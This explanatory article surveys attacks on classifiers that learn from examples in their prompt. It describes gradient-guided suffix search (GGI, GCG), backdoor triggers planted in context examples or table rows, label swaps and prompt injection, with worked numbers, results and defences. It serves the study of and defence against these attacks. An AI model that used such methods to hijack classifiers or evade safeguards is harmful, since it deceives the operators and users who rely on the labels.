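# Gradient-based attacks, backdoors and prompt injection against classifiers that rely on in-context examples

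## How a classifier works from examples in its prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a task from examples in its input, without any change to the model. For example, to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, a company can give a large language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) a short instruction, a few labeled reviews, and then a new review. The model predicts the new review's label. A bank can do much the same with the rows of a table. A system that assigns labels this way is called an in-context classifier.

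The examples in the prompt serve the same purpose as an ordinary classifier's training set, but outsiders can sometimes write to the prompt. Researchers have published many methods for manipulating such classifiers, under overlapping names such as adversarial examples, context poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection. These methods all exploit the same mechanism, which is simple enough to describe in full.

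### One prompt and its parts

Take a classifier for film reviews. Its instruction, I, tells the model to label each review positive or negative. Its context, C, holds four labelled examples:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | positive |
| Two hours I will not get back | negative |
| The whole cast is superb | positive |
| Dull from the first scene | negative |

The query, x, is a review with no label: "Slow to start, but I loved the ending." The model receives all of this as one input, p = [I; C; x], where the semicolon means "followed by". This is a shortened form of the notation in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023), whose notation also includes the template, the fixed pattern that puts every review next to its label. The query follows the same pattern with the label left blank, and the model fills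 in the blank.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Suppose that at the end of p the word "positive" gets a probability of 0.62 and "negative" gets 0.21, with the remaining 0.17 spread over all other tokens. The classifier compares the probabilities of the two label words and returns "positive". If it reports a confidence, it can rescale the two probabilities to sum to one, which gives "positive" 0.62 / 0.83, or about 75 per cent.

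This procedure doesn't check whether the labels in C are true. The 0.62 depends on the four reviews, their labels and their order.

### No training step

A training program runs an ordinary classifier on labelled examples, measures its errors and gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. In-context learning instead puts the examples in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples in this way. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts this with fine-tuning, in which further training adapts the weights to the task.

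The examples act at the moment of prediction. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) counts this as an advantage for developers, because changing the prompt immediately gives them what amounts to a new model. Attackers get the same advantage. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) points out that someone could put a false row into a live table, let it affect one prediction, and then delete it. But He, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe a difficulty for attackers in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*. Older poisoning methods exploit the objective that a training program optimises, and in-context learning has no explicit objective of that kind.

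A classifier's answers can also vary with changes to the prompt when nobody is attacking it. *Calibrate Before Use* found that models favour labels that appear often among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general. Moving the last negative review to the top of the film classifier's context might change its answer. A change in label after an edit to the context is therefore weak evidence of an attack by itself.

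### Examples as evidence about the task

Why should four examples be enough? The best-known answer comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*; the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian reading of the phenomenon. On their account the model has already met a great many tasks, or "concepts", in its training text. The examples tell it which one it is facing. In symbols, with θ running over the candidate tasks:

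$$P(y \mid C, x) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta, C, x)\; P(\theta \mid C, x)$$

The first factor is the model's prediction given that the task is θ. The second is the probability it assigns to θ being the task. In the paper's example, a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 ranks "Polish" highest, although the prompt doesn't state that the task is to give nationalities.

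Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top choice approaches the best possible one as the prompt includes more examples. The proof assumes that training documents come from a simple statistical generator (a mixture of hidden Markov models) and that the intended task differs enough from other possible tasks. Real training text doesn't exactly satisfy either assumption.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, took the idea to working language models. They write the belief as odds between one concept and its complement:

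log odds after the examples = log odds before + log likelihood ratio of the examples

The last term measures how much better the examples fit the concept than its complement. In an invented case, the film classifier has two candidate concepts, normal labelling and reversed labelling, with starting odds of 99 to 1 for normal, and each example with a reversed label triples the odds of reversed labelling. The belief in reversed labelling is then 21 per cent after three such examples, 45 per cent after four and 71 per cent after five, so a few false labels have little effect on the answer, but one or two more can change it.

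Bigelow and colleagues found this S-shaped curve in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. They asked the model whether it would make a given statement and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Their fitted formula predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98 across five sets of questions. In the fits, each example adds less evidence than the one before, so the constant factor of three above is a simplification. They also tried a financial sentiment task with permuted labels, which is close to the invented case.

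Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reject the stronger claim that the models are Bayesian learners. They tested whether the models satisfy the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen eight examples and gives a 70 per cent probability that the next label is positive. If it then continues the sequence with labels it generates itself, it receives no new evidence, so its average forecast for later labels should stay at 70 per cent. Falck and colleagues found that the models' forecasts drift instead. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) lists the affected models as GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, and reports that the drift was clearest on long sequences. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) notes that these were synthetic and toy tasks, and proposes a way to stabilise the forecasts.

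The two results are compatible. A formula can predict how a model's answers change as examples are added even if the model breaks the rules of probability in other ways, and an account of attacks needs only that prediction. However, the Bayesian formula does not guarantee how any particular model will weigh a false example.

### Tables in place of text

A tabular foundation model classifies rows of a table the way the film classifier classifies reviews. Each context row holds feature values, such as income and loan size, and a label, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". The query is a row without its label. There is usually no instruction, so the input is just p = [C; x]. The model labels the query in a single pass through its network, without changing its weights.

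Developers train these models in advance, mostly on large numbers of synthetic tables. For these models, Bayesian prediction is closer to a design goal than to a hypothesis about how they work. Alparslan describes them as approximating the prediction that follows from combining the distribution of synthetic tables with the rows in the context.

The two model families that matter most here, TabPFN and TabICL, differ in the last step. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developer's technical report, describes a weighted vote over the context labels:

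$$P(\text{class } c) = \sum_{j} a_j \,[\,y_j = c\,], \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1$$

The bracket equals one if row j has label c and zero otherwise. The weight a_j is larger when the model's internal representations of row j and the query match more closely. If four context rows have weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and labels repaid, defaulted, repaid and defaulted, "repaid" wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If someone changes the first row's label to "defaulted", then "defaulted" wins by 0.8 to 0.2. In practice, one false label can also change the weights of other rows, because the labels enter the representations from which the weights are computed. TabICL instead feeds its representation of the query row into a small neural network that returns the label, so it has no visible vote of this kind.

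These classifiers can now use far more examples than the word "prompt" suggests. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives a limit of one million context rows and claims first place on seven benchmarks. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) makes the more measured claim that tabular foundation models frequently match or beat the tree-based methods that long led the field, and reports that their accuracy depends heavily on the number of context rows. Operators therefore have a reason to load as many rows as they can. TabPFN-3.5 can also process the context once and score later queries against a stored copy. An edit to the source table then takes effect only when the operator next rebuilds that copy.

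### Loss, gradients and access

Attackers need a way to measure whether a change to the input helps. They usually use the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a chosen label. In the film example, the loss for "positive" is −ln 0.62, about 0.48, and the loss for "negative" is −ln 0.21, about 1.56. An attacker who wants the answer "negative" looks for changes to p that lower the loss for "negative".

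A gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in the calculation. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and compute gradients for the input, since every token enters the model as a list of numbers. The attacker can use these gradients to find replacement tokens that should lower the loss, but still has to try them, because no token lies halfway between, for example, "dull" and "superb". Numeric columns in a table are easier to alter because their values can change by small amounts.

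Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and high for strings of unrelated tokens. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) notes that perplexity readily exposes fixed words inserted into a sentence but tends to miss changes that leave the sentence fluent.

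An attacker needs access to a model's weights to compute its gradients. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit queries and see labels or confidence scores. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For in-context classifiers, the main difference is whether the attacker has the weights and gradients or sees only outputs.

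An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their ability to change its input. Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker is a model publisher who has the gradients and also appends text to the examples. Alparslan's attacker knows nothing about the model and never touches it, but can overwrite rows in the table that supplies the context. This second attacker is correctly called "black-box", but that doesn't mean the attacker is weak.

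### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose an attacker alters the film classifier's context, but not the queries, to make the classifier label negative reviews as positive. The classifier labels ten invented queries twice, once with the original context and once with the altered one.

| Query | True label | Original context | Altered context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | negative | positive |
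| 2 | negative | negative | positive |
| 3 | negative | negative | positive |
| 4 | negative | negative | negative |
| 5 | negative | negative | negative |
| 6 | negative | positive | positive |
| 7 | positive | positive | positive |
| 8 | positive | positive | positive |
| 9 | positive | positive | positive |
| 10 | positive | negative | positive |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified queries. The classifier gets eight of ten right (80 per cent) with the original context and six with the altered one. Both figures count as clean accuracy because the queries are unmodified in both runs, so a study that attacks the context must specify which context it used. Work on backdoors, which take effect only when a particular word or pattern appears, generally measures clean accuracy on the tampered system to check that the system still behaves normally. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text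 classifiers, does this.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked cases that receive the attacker's chosen label, and its value depends on which cases count. *BITE* counts test cases whose true label differs from the target. Here those are queries 1 to 6, and the model labels four of them positive, so the ASR is 67 per cent. Alparslan counts only cases that the model labelled correctly before the attack, which excludes query 6 and leaves three successes in five, or 60 per cent. Counting all ten queries would inflate the ASR to 80 per cent, because half of the successes would be positive reviews with the right label.

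ASR also needs a baseline, because some negative reviews receive the target label without an attack. Query 6 did, so the baseline here is one in six, or 17 per cent, and the attack added 50 percentage points to that. Baselines can be just as large in real tests. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, the four language models that Zhou and colleagues tested mislabelled between 6 and 24 per cent of negative reviews when the examples in the prompt were untouched.

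When an attack rewrites the query itself, its success rate should be compared with a clean model's error rate on the same rewritten queries, rather than with the ordinary error rate, because the rewriting may confuse a clean model too. Shen and colleagues trained one BERT model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then gave both the same rewritten SST-2 sentences. With a poetic style as the supposed trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93 per cent on the poisoned model and 79 per cent on the clean one. The clean model's rate was high partly because the rewriting produced odd text and sometimes changed the sentiment, which made the "wrong" label correct. With a fixed inserted word as the trigger, the ASR was 100 per cent on the poisoned model and 9 per cent on the clean one. Although the two attacks had similar success rates on the poisoned model, the gap between the poisoned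 and clean models was 14 points for the poetic style and 91 for the inserted word.

The same check applies to in-context classifiers and consists of running the modified queries with an untampered context. If the attack adds examples, the comparison should add examples too. Alparslan inserts copies of the query row with a false label, and in a control run inserts identical copies with the true label, which separates the effect of the false label from that of adding the copies.

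## What tells gradient-based attacks, backdoors and prompt injection apart

"Gradient-based attack", "backdoor" and "prompt injection" describe different features of an attack, and a single attack can have all three. "Gradient-based" describes how the attacker found the hostile text. "Backdoor" describes when the attack takes effect. "Prompt injection" describes where the text enters the system and, on the stricter definition, also means that the model obeys it as an instruction.

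Four questions are enough to place most attacks on an in-context classifier:

- Where does the hostile text enter? It may enter through the instruction, the examples or the query, or through training data that alters the model's weights.
- How did the attacker find it? An attacker can write the text by hand, try many versions and read the model's outputs, or compute gradients. "Prompt-based" means that a person or another language model worded the text.
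- When does it act? Some attacks affect every query, and others affect only queries that contain a trigger.
- What does the attacker want? The aim may be lower accuracy overall, one fixed label for many queries, or a wrong label in one chosen case.

### Four attacks on the film classifier

Take the film classifier again, with its four labelled reviews. Here are four ways to attack it.

In a suffix attack, someone with access to the model's gradients adds a few words to the end of each example review to push the classifier towards "positive" regardless of the query. Zhou and colleagues published one such attack.

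In a trigger attack, someone adds an innocuous remark about the cinema's seats to the negative examples without changing their labels. The classifier handles ordinary reviews as before but labels a review "negative" when it contains that remark. This is a simplified form of ICLAttack, which *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates without changing any of the model's weights.

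In a label swap, someone who can edit the examples reverses two of the four labels, and the classifier makes more mistakes on all sorts of queries.

In an instruction attack, someone writing a negative review adds an instruction for the model to label the review positive. The examples and the operator's instruction do not change.

| Attack | Where it enters | How the attacker found it | When it acts | Aim |
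|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | examples | gradients | on every query | "positive" for all |
| Trigger | examples, then query | by hand | on queries with the remark | "negative" for those queries |
| Label swap | examples | by hand | on every query | lower accuracy |
| Instruction | query | by hand | on the review that contains it | "positive" for that review |

An attacker can change one entry in a row without changing the others. If the attacker uses gradients to choose the remark about the seats, the trigger attack becomes gradient-based but is still a backdoor. It also remains a backdoor if the attacker plants the trigger by fine-tuning the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did in 2023. An attacker can also compute the wording of the instruction attack. NIST's current taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists Neural Exec, a technique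 that uses optimisation to generate strings that get a model to carry out injected instructions.

Some gradient-based attacks need only the victim model's outputs. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to imitate the victim's output probabilities. They used the imitation's gradients to alter rows of data, then tried those rows on the victim.

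### What makes an attack a backdoor

Write f(C, x) for the label that the classifier gives to query x with context C. Let C′ be the tampered context, τ the trigger and t the attacker's label. An ideal backdoor in the context then satisfies three conditions, for queries whose normal label isn't t:

$$f(C', x+\tau) = t, \qquad f(C', x) = f(C, x), \qquad f(C, x+\tau) = f(C, x)$$

With the tampered context, a query that contains the trigger gets the attacker's label, and the same query without the trigger gets its usual label. With the original context, the trigger has no effect. Real attacks meet these conditions for most queries but not all. The suffix attack doesn't meet them because it also gives ordinary queries the attacker's label.

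The third condition is needed because researchers use the word "trigger" in two senses. Vassilev and colleagues describe "universal adversarial triggers", strings that are found using gradients and produce a desired response regardless of the rest of the input. These strings work on models that nobody has tampered with, so they don't need a backdoor. The control run described earlier, which uses an untampered context, distinguishes them from backdoor triggers if the model's weights are also clean.

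One variant of ICLAttack is harder to classify because its trigger is the wording of the template around the examples and the query, rather than anything in a review. Zhao and colleagues note that the attack is active whenever the malicious template is in use, even if the user's text is clean. It therefore acts on every query the user sends, but only while the operator keeps that template. Whether it counts as a backdoor depends on whether the template counts as part of the query.

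Measurements show the difference between an attack that always acts and one that acts only when a trigger is present. Nassiri and colleagues tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on network traffic, with 2,000 labelled rows in each context. On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, they first relabelled malicious rows as benign. At the largest dose tested, 20 per cent, accuracy on unmodified queries was 98.9 per cent for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2 per cent for TabICL. They then planted a backdoor by giving just ten rows a trigger pattern and a "benign" label. TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9 per cent of malicious queries with the trigger as benign, and TabICL classified 99.7 per cent of them as benign. Even with the backdoor in 20 per cent of the rows, accuracy on ordinary queries stayed above 99.8 per cent.

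Both attacks use false labels in the context, but an operator who monitored only ordinary accuracy would have missed the backdoor. The percentages don't show that backdoors are stronger in general, because one set measures accuracy on all queries and the other measures success on malicious queries containing the trigger. In at least one version, the trigger was conspicuous because it set the chosen features ten standard deviations above their mean.

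It also mattered which part of the input the attack changed. When Nassiri and colleagues used the imitation network to alter the query instead, they also fooled XGBoost, a conventional tree-based classifier that reads no context. On the same dataset, the optimised changes beat random noise of equal size by up to 38 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and 38.5 for XGBoost. Their attack could alter every feature freely, so some of the altered rows may not be traffic that anyone could send. Still, the result suggests attacks through the query exploit a weakness that in-context classifiers share with ordinary ones.

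### Disputes over "poisoning"

Most definitions of poisoning and backdoors predate in-context classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues confine poisoning to the training stage and treat backdoors as a form of it. They use "evasion" for attacks on a deployed model that modify the item to be classified. Tampering with the examples in a prompt fits neither definition, because the examples are supplied after deployment but serve the same purpose as training data.

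Other researchers use the word "poisoning" in different ways. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, also restrict it to training. Alparslan, by contrast, uses it for tampering with in-context examples, as do He and colleagues. Nassiri and colleagues assign such attacks to a separate stage, "context-time", and include their own backdoor in it because the context links the trigger to the label.

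*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) defines backdoor attacks as ones that poison training samples or model weights. However, one of its three classes of backdoor attack, "no fine-tuning", includes attacks that use in-context examples and change neither. Defining a backdoor by its behaviour, as in the three conditions above, removes the contradiction because the definition then applies whether someone planted the backdoor in the context or in the weights.

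*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* divides attackers' goals into untargeted, targeted and backdoor, but a backdoor isn't a goal in the same sense as the other two. An attacker could use a backdoor to force a single label or to make the classifier unreliable whenever the trigger appears.

Nassiri and colleagues also sort attacks by two features that the four questions leave out: whether the altered examples keep their true labels, and whether they look like genuine data. The examples in ICLAttack are correctly labelled, so a defender's search for wrong labels would find nothing. An attacker confined to genuine, correctly labelled rows is even harder to detect, but may achieve little. Nassiri and colleagues filled up to 20 per cent of the context with genuine rows that lay close to the opposite class and found no systematic loss of accuracy. They tested only this way of choosing rows, on two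 datasets that the models already classified almost perfectly.

### Prompt injection in the wide and the narrow sense

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a text, would follow instructions in the text instead of translating it. Willison (2022) wrote about the demonstration the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) credits him with the name.

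Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting in whatever username a visitor types. The copy of Willison's post in the AI Incident Database gives an example in which the "username" ends the intended command and adds another that deletes a table. Programmers can prevent this by passing the data separately from the command. Vassilev and colleagues observe that language models, however, receive instructions and data through the same channel.

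The security firm NCC Group uses "prompt injection" in the narrow sense, for attacks in which attackers put instructions into data fields they control and the model can't tell these from the operator's. Vassilev and colleagues' glossary defines the term more widely, as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, also describes the vulnerability as joining a carefully written prompt to untrusted input, though his example of such input is an instruction.

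Vassilev and colleagues further divide prompt injection by who supplies the text. In direct injection, it comes from the system's main user. In indirect injection, it comes from a third party who controls something the model reads, such as a web page or a document, and the main user is often the victim. Suppose a film review contains an instruction. The injection is direct if the reviewer submits the review to the film classifier, and indirect if the operator collects the same review from a website.

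However, NIST's taxonomy isn't consistent about whether prompt injection requires instructions. It describes direct injection as instructions that the user adds, but its indirect injection category includes "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker changes the system's answers to particular questions by planting documents in a collection it searches. A planted document can do this by stating something false, without telling the model to do anything. By the same logic, a false row in a table that feeds TabPFN would count as indirect prompt injection.

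Zhou and colleagues call their suffix attack "prompt injection", but the suffixes are stray words that contain no instruction. The attack fits even the glossary's broad definition poorly, because that definition requires untrusted input from outside, and the attacker here is the model's publisher, whom the operator presumably trusts.

The wide usage is defensible because an operator must first ask who can write to the prompt, regardless of whether the hostile text is an order, a false label or a string of odd words. It can also be hard to say what counts as an instruction, since a string found with gradients may look meaningless to a person and still affect the model much as an order would. A definition based on who is trusted to write to the prompt avoids having to decide.

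The argument for the narrow usage of "prompt injection" is that it better predicts which defences will work. If the model is following an instruction in a review, a defence that makes it ignore such instructions should help. That defence shouldn't help if the attacker has swapped two labels, because there is no instruction to ignore. The narrow usage also sensibly excludes attacks on tabular foundation models that read only numbers and labels, since false rows give these models no instructions to follow.

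A tester can partly check whether a model is obeying an instruction by reversing the meaning of the suspect text, for instance by having it ask for "negative" instead of "positive". If the label changes to match, and the label word alone has less effect than the full instruction, the model is probably obeying. The test doesn't work on stray suffix words because they have no meaning to reverse. The narrow usage is therefore more useful for choosing defences than the wide one, which means little more than that an untrusted person can write to the prompt.

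### When a defence should carry over

If the names of the attack families describe different features, they are a poor guide to which defences will work. A better hypothesis is that a defence that works against one attack will also work against another if it acts on a property both attacks share.

Zhou and colleagues' defence adds clean examples to the prompt, an idea they took partly from defences against backdoors. They present their attack as an alternative to backdoors because it needs no trigger in the user's query. But backdoors in the context and suffixes on the examples both work through altered examples, so clean examples might counteract either. The hypothesis gives much less reason to expect clean examples to help against an instruction in the query.

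It makes similar predictions for other defences:

- Controlling who can edit the examples should stop the suffix attack, the trigger attack and the label swap, provided that the attacker is someone the control excludes. It should do nothing about the instruction attack.
- Marking the query as untrusted data, one of the measures that Vassilev and colleagues list, should help against the instruction attack and have no effect on swapped labels.
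- A perplexity filter, which rejects improbable wording, should catch some gradient-found suffixes and miss a fluent remark about the cinema's seats.
- Making small random changes to the prompt several times and combining the answers should disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. Swapped labels should survive if the changes affect only the wording of the reviews.

The perplexity filter shows a weakness in the hypothesis. Gradient-based attacks often produce oddly worded text, but they don't have to. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can also require low perplexity in the search. A defence that relies on a property the attacker can easily avoid may therefore fail even against the attack it was built for. Testing the hypothesis requires adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence.

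Researchers also have to name the property before the test. Any two attacks share something, so a researcher could always find a common property after a defence had worked. In a fair test, researchers would state which attacks the defence should stop and which it should miss, then run all of them on the same model and data and count successes in the same way. A defence that filters instructions out of reviews but also restores the accuracy lost to swapped labels would be a clear counterexample.

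## Adversarial wording found by gradients or repeated queries

The suffix attack on the film classifier depends on finding a few words that push the model towards "positive" for any query. Nobody could guess these words by reading the reviews, so researchers search for them with gradients or by repeated trial.

### Ranking words that can't be nudged

An attack on an image classifier can adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, give two reasons why this doesn't work directly on text: words are discrete, and it is hard to define a small change to a text.

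Trying every word is possible in principle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one suffix token on each of eight examples, there are 400,000 single-token changes to test, and each test means running the model. Gradients offer a shortcut. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current suffix token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the model), the estimated effect of switching to another token is

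$$\text{change in loss} \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot g$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, g is (0.5, −1), and the switch changes the embedding by (−0.4, 0.6). The estimated change in loss is −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. One forward and one backward pass through the model give g for every suffix position. Scoring the whole vocabulary then takes only simple multiplication.

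The estimate is accurate for small changes to the embedding. Replacing one word with another changes the embedding a lot, so the attacker can use the ranking only as a shortlist.

### Greedy gradient-guided injection

Zhou and colleagues call their version of this search greedy gradient-guided injection (GGI). It adapts two earlier methods that use token gradients. AutoPrompt (2020) used them to write prompts that draw out a model's knowledge, and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG, 2023) used them to find suffixes that make chat models comply with harmful requests.

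The attacker starts with the instruction, the labelled examples, a target label and a few training queries. The search then runs as follows:

1. Append starting tokens to the text of each example, leaving its label unchanged.
2. Run the model on a training query and compute the loss for the target label.
3. At each suffix position, use the gradient to rank every token in the vocabulary, and shortlist the k tokens with the largest estimated fall in loss.
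4. Pool the shortlists and draw a random batch of candidates.
5. Run the model with each candidate in the batch and keep the suffixes that give the lowest loss.
6. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of iterations.

Here is one iteration with invented numbers. The context holds two reviews, each with the one-token suffix "the". The training query is a negative review, and the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.20, so the loss for that label is 1.61. The attacker shortlists two tokens per position and draws a batch of three.

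| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | In the batch? | Probability of "positive" | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" on review 1 | −0.9 | yes | 0.19 | 1.66 |
| "river" on review 1 | −0.7 | yes | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| "cloud" on review 2 | −0.8 | yes | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| "seven" on review 2 | −0.5 | no | not run | not run |

"Lamp" had the best estimate but slightly raised the loss. The search keeps "river", and the next iteration starts from a loss of 1.20 and recomputes the gradients.

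The random draw in step 4 helps the search escape dead ends. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a strictly greedy GCG search uses only gradients near the current suffix, so it can settle on a poor one. The paper's own remedy is to pick tokens at random, with probabilities based on their gradients.

### Results on film reviews and news

For film reviews, Zhou and colleagues learned the suffixes from two training queries and tested them on 1,000 others. The target label was always "positive", so a successful attack drives accuracy on negative reviews towards zero. The table shows that accuracy, in per cent, for LLaMA3.1-8b, the newest model in their sentiment tests. The reviews come from two datasets, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes (RT). Each figure is an average over five random selections of examples.

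| Attack | SST-2, 2 examples | SST-2, 4 | SST-2, 8 | RT, 2 | RT, 4 | RT, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 91.6 | 81.0 | 91.9 | 95.7 | 91.4 |
| Typos | 84.6 | 87.6 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 90.4 |
| Square | 87.6 | 86.8 | 68.4 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 75.6 |
| Greedy | 53.0 | 88.4 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 94.9 | 91.2 |
| GGI | 73.4 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 87.8 | 33.8 | 0.0 |

With eight examples on SST-2, GGI cut accuracy on negative reviews from 81.0 to 0.0 per cent and raised accuracy on positive ones to 100 per cent. With two examples, it cut accuracy on negative reviews only from 86.0 to 73.4 per cent.

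The other three attacks use no gradients. Greedy searches the vocabulary for the token that lowers the loss most. Square, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, changes a subset of the tokens at a time and keeps the values with the lowest loss. The typo attack replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. On LLaMA3.1-8b, Greedy did more damage than GGI with two examples but far less with four or eight.

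Gradients helped less on older models. On LLaMA-13b with eight examples, GGI and Greedy both cut accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews to zero. With four examples, Greedy cut it to 3.0 per cent and GGI to 13.4 per cent. On the small model OPT-2.7b, even typos cut accuracy on negative reviews to zero, although with two examples that model classified only 38.6 per cent of them correctly before any attack.

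Zhou and colleagues also plotted the loss during the search on another older model, GPT2-XL. GGI's loss fell steadily, while the losses of Greedy and Square went up and down. The plot counts iterations, which may take more computing for one method than for another. The fluctuations are odd, because a search that accepts a change only if it lowers the loss can't get worse on a fixed set of queries. These versions of Greedy and Square may therefore be weaker than query-based search needs to be.

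Zhou and colleagues conclude that models become easier to hijack as the number of examples grows. But each extra example in their tests also had its own suffix, so the attacker controlled four times as many positions with eight examples as with two. Adding examples without suffixes often made models harder to hijack, and the paper's proposed defence relies on this effect.

The pattern also did not hold on AG's News, a set of news articles on four topics, where the target was "tech". With four examples, GGI cut LLaMA-7b's accuracy from 68.2 to 0.0 per cent on world news and from 96.8 to 20.0 per cent on sports. With eight examples, accuracy under attack was 29.6 per cent on world news and 56.0 per cent on sports.

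### Reusing and spotting the suffixes

An attacker may not know which examples will appear next to the suffixes, so Zhou and colleagues attached the same suffixes to three different sets of examples from SST-2 and three from Rotten Tomatoes. The attack success rates stayed high on queries from both datasets. Suffixes learned on Rotten Tomatoes also worked on SST-2. An attacker can therefore prepare suffixes in advance, which makes the attack more practical. This is a modest form of transfer, though, because both datasets consist of film reviews with the same two labels, and the tests changed the examples and queries but not the model.

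The suffixes can be reused, perhaps partly because the model attends to them more than to the reviews. In a single prompt that Zhou and colleagues examined, LLaMA-7b's attention shifted from the query to two suffix tokens. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found a similar effect for GCG suffixes on chat models, and cutting the flow of information from the suffix to the last tokens before the answer made the attacks fail. The position of the adversarial tokens might also matter. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the end of an example is the best place for them. In the jailbreak tests reported in *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that moving GCG's tokens within the prompt substantially changed the attack's success rate.

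GGI's suffixes are hard to detect from the perplexity of the whole prompt. Zhou and colleagues measured it on 100 prompts with four examples each and found only a slight increase for GGI, Greedy and Square, but a large one for typos. They conclude that these three attacks would be hard to catch with a perplexity filter. However, averaging over a whole prompt can obscure a few very odd words. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3, which is a perplexity of about 20. Adding four suffix tokens with a loss of 10 each raises the perplexity only to about 26, even though each of those tokens stands out on its own. The result is therefore evidence against filters that score whole prompts, but weaker evidence against filters such as ONION, which look for individual outlier words.

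### advICL: searching with outputs alone

An attacker without gradients can still make small edits to the examples and check how the model's output changes. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called advICL, which leaves the query and all the labels unchanged. The method needs the model's score for each possible label, so an attacker who sees only the final answer can't use it in this form.

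The search starts from one query whose true label the attacker knows. It deletes words from the examples one at a time and ranks their importance by how far each deletion moves the score for the true label. Then, for each word in ranked order, it tries inserting a character, deleting one, swapping characters and replacing the word, and keeps the edit that lowers the true label's score most. The search ends when the predicted label changes or the attempts run out.

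Each edited example must also stay close to its original. A separate model converts both versions into vectors, and their cosine similarity must be at least 0.8 (it is 1 when the vectors point the same way). Applying this limit to each example separately made the edits less noticeable than applying a single limit to the whole prompt. With eight SST-2 examples, human annotators judged 90 per cent of the successful attacks coherent, grammatical and fluent, compared with 74 per cent under the single limit.

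The table shows results for LLaMA-7B, in per cent, as the number of examples rises from one to eight. The other datasets are DBpedia (topics of encyclopedia articles), TREC (types of question) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another). The attack success rate covers only queries that the model labelled correctly before the attack, and any wrong label counts as a success.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
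|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 71.0 → 77.8 | 28.8 → 1.8 | 59.4 → 97.7 |
| TREC | 53.4 → 58.4 | 31.0 → 5.4 | 41.9 → 90.8 |
| RTE | 73.4 → 61.8 | 16.4 → 0.0 | 77.6 → 100 |
| SST-2 | 69.0 → 92.2 | 40.0 → 40.2 | 41.9 → 56.4 |

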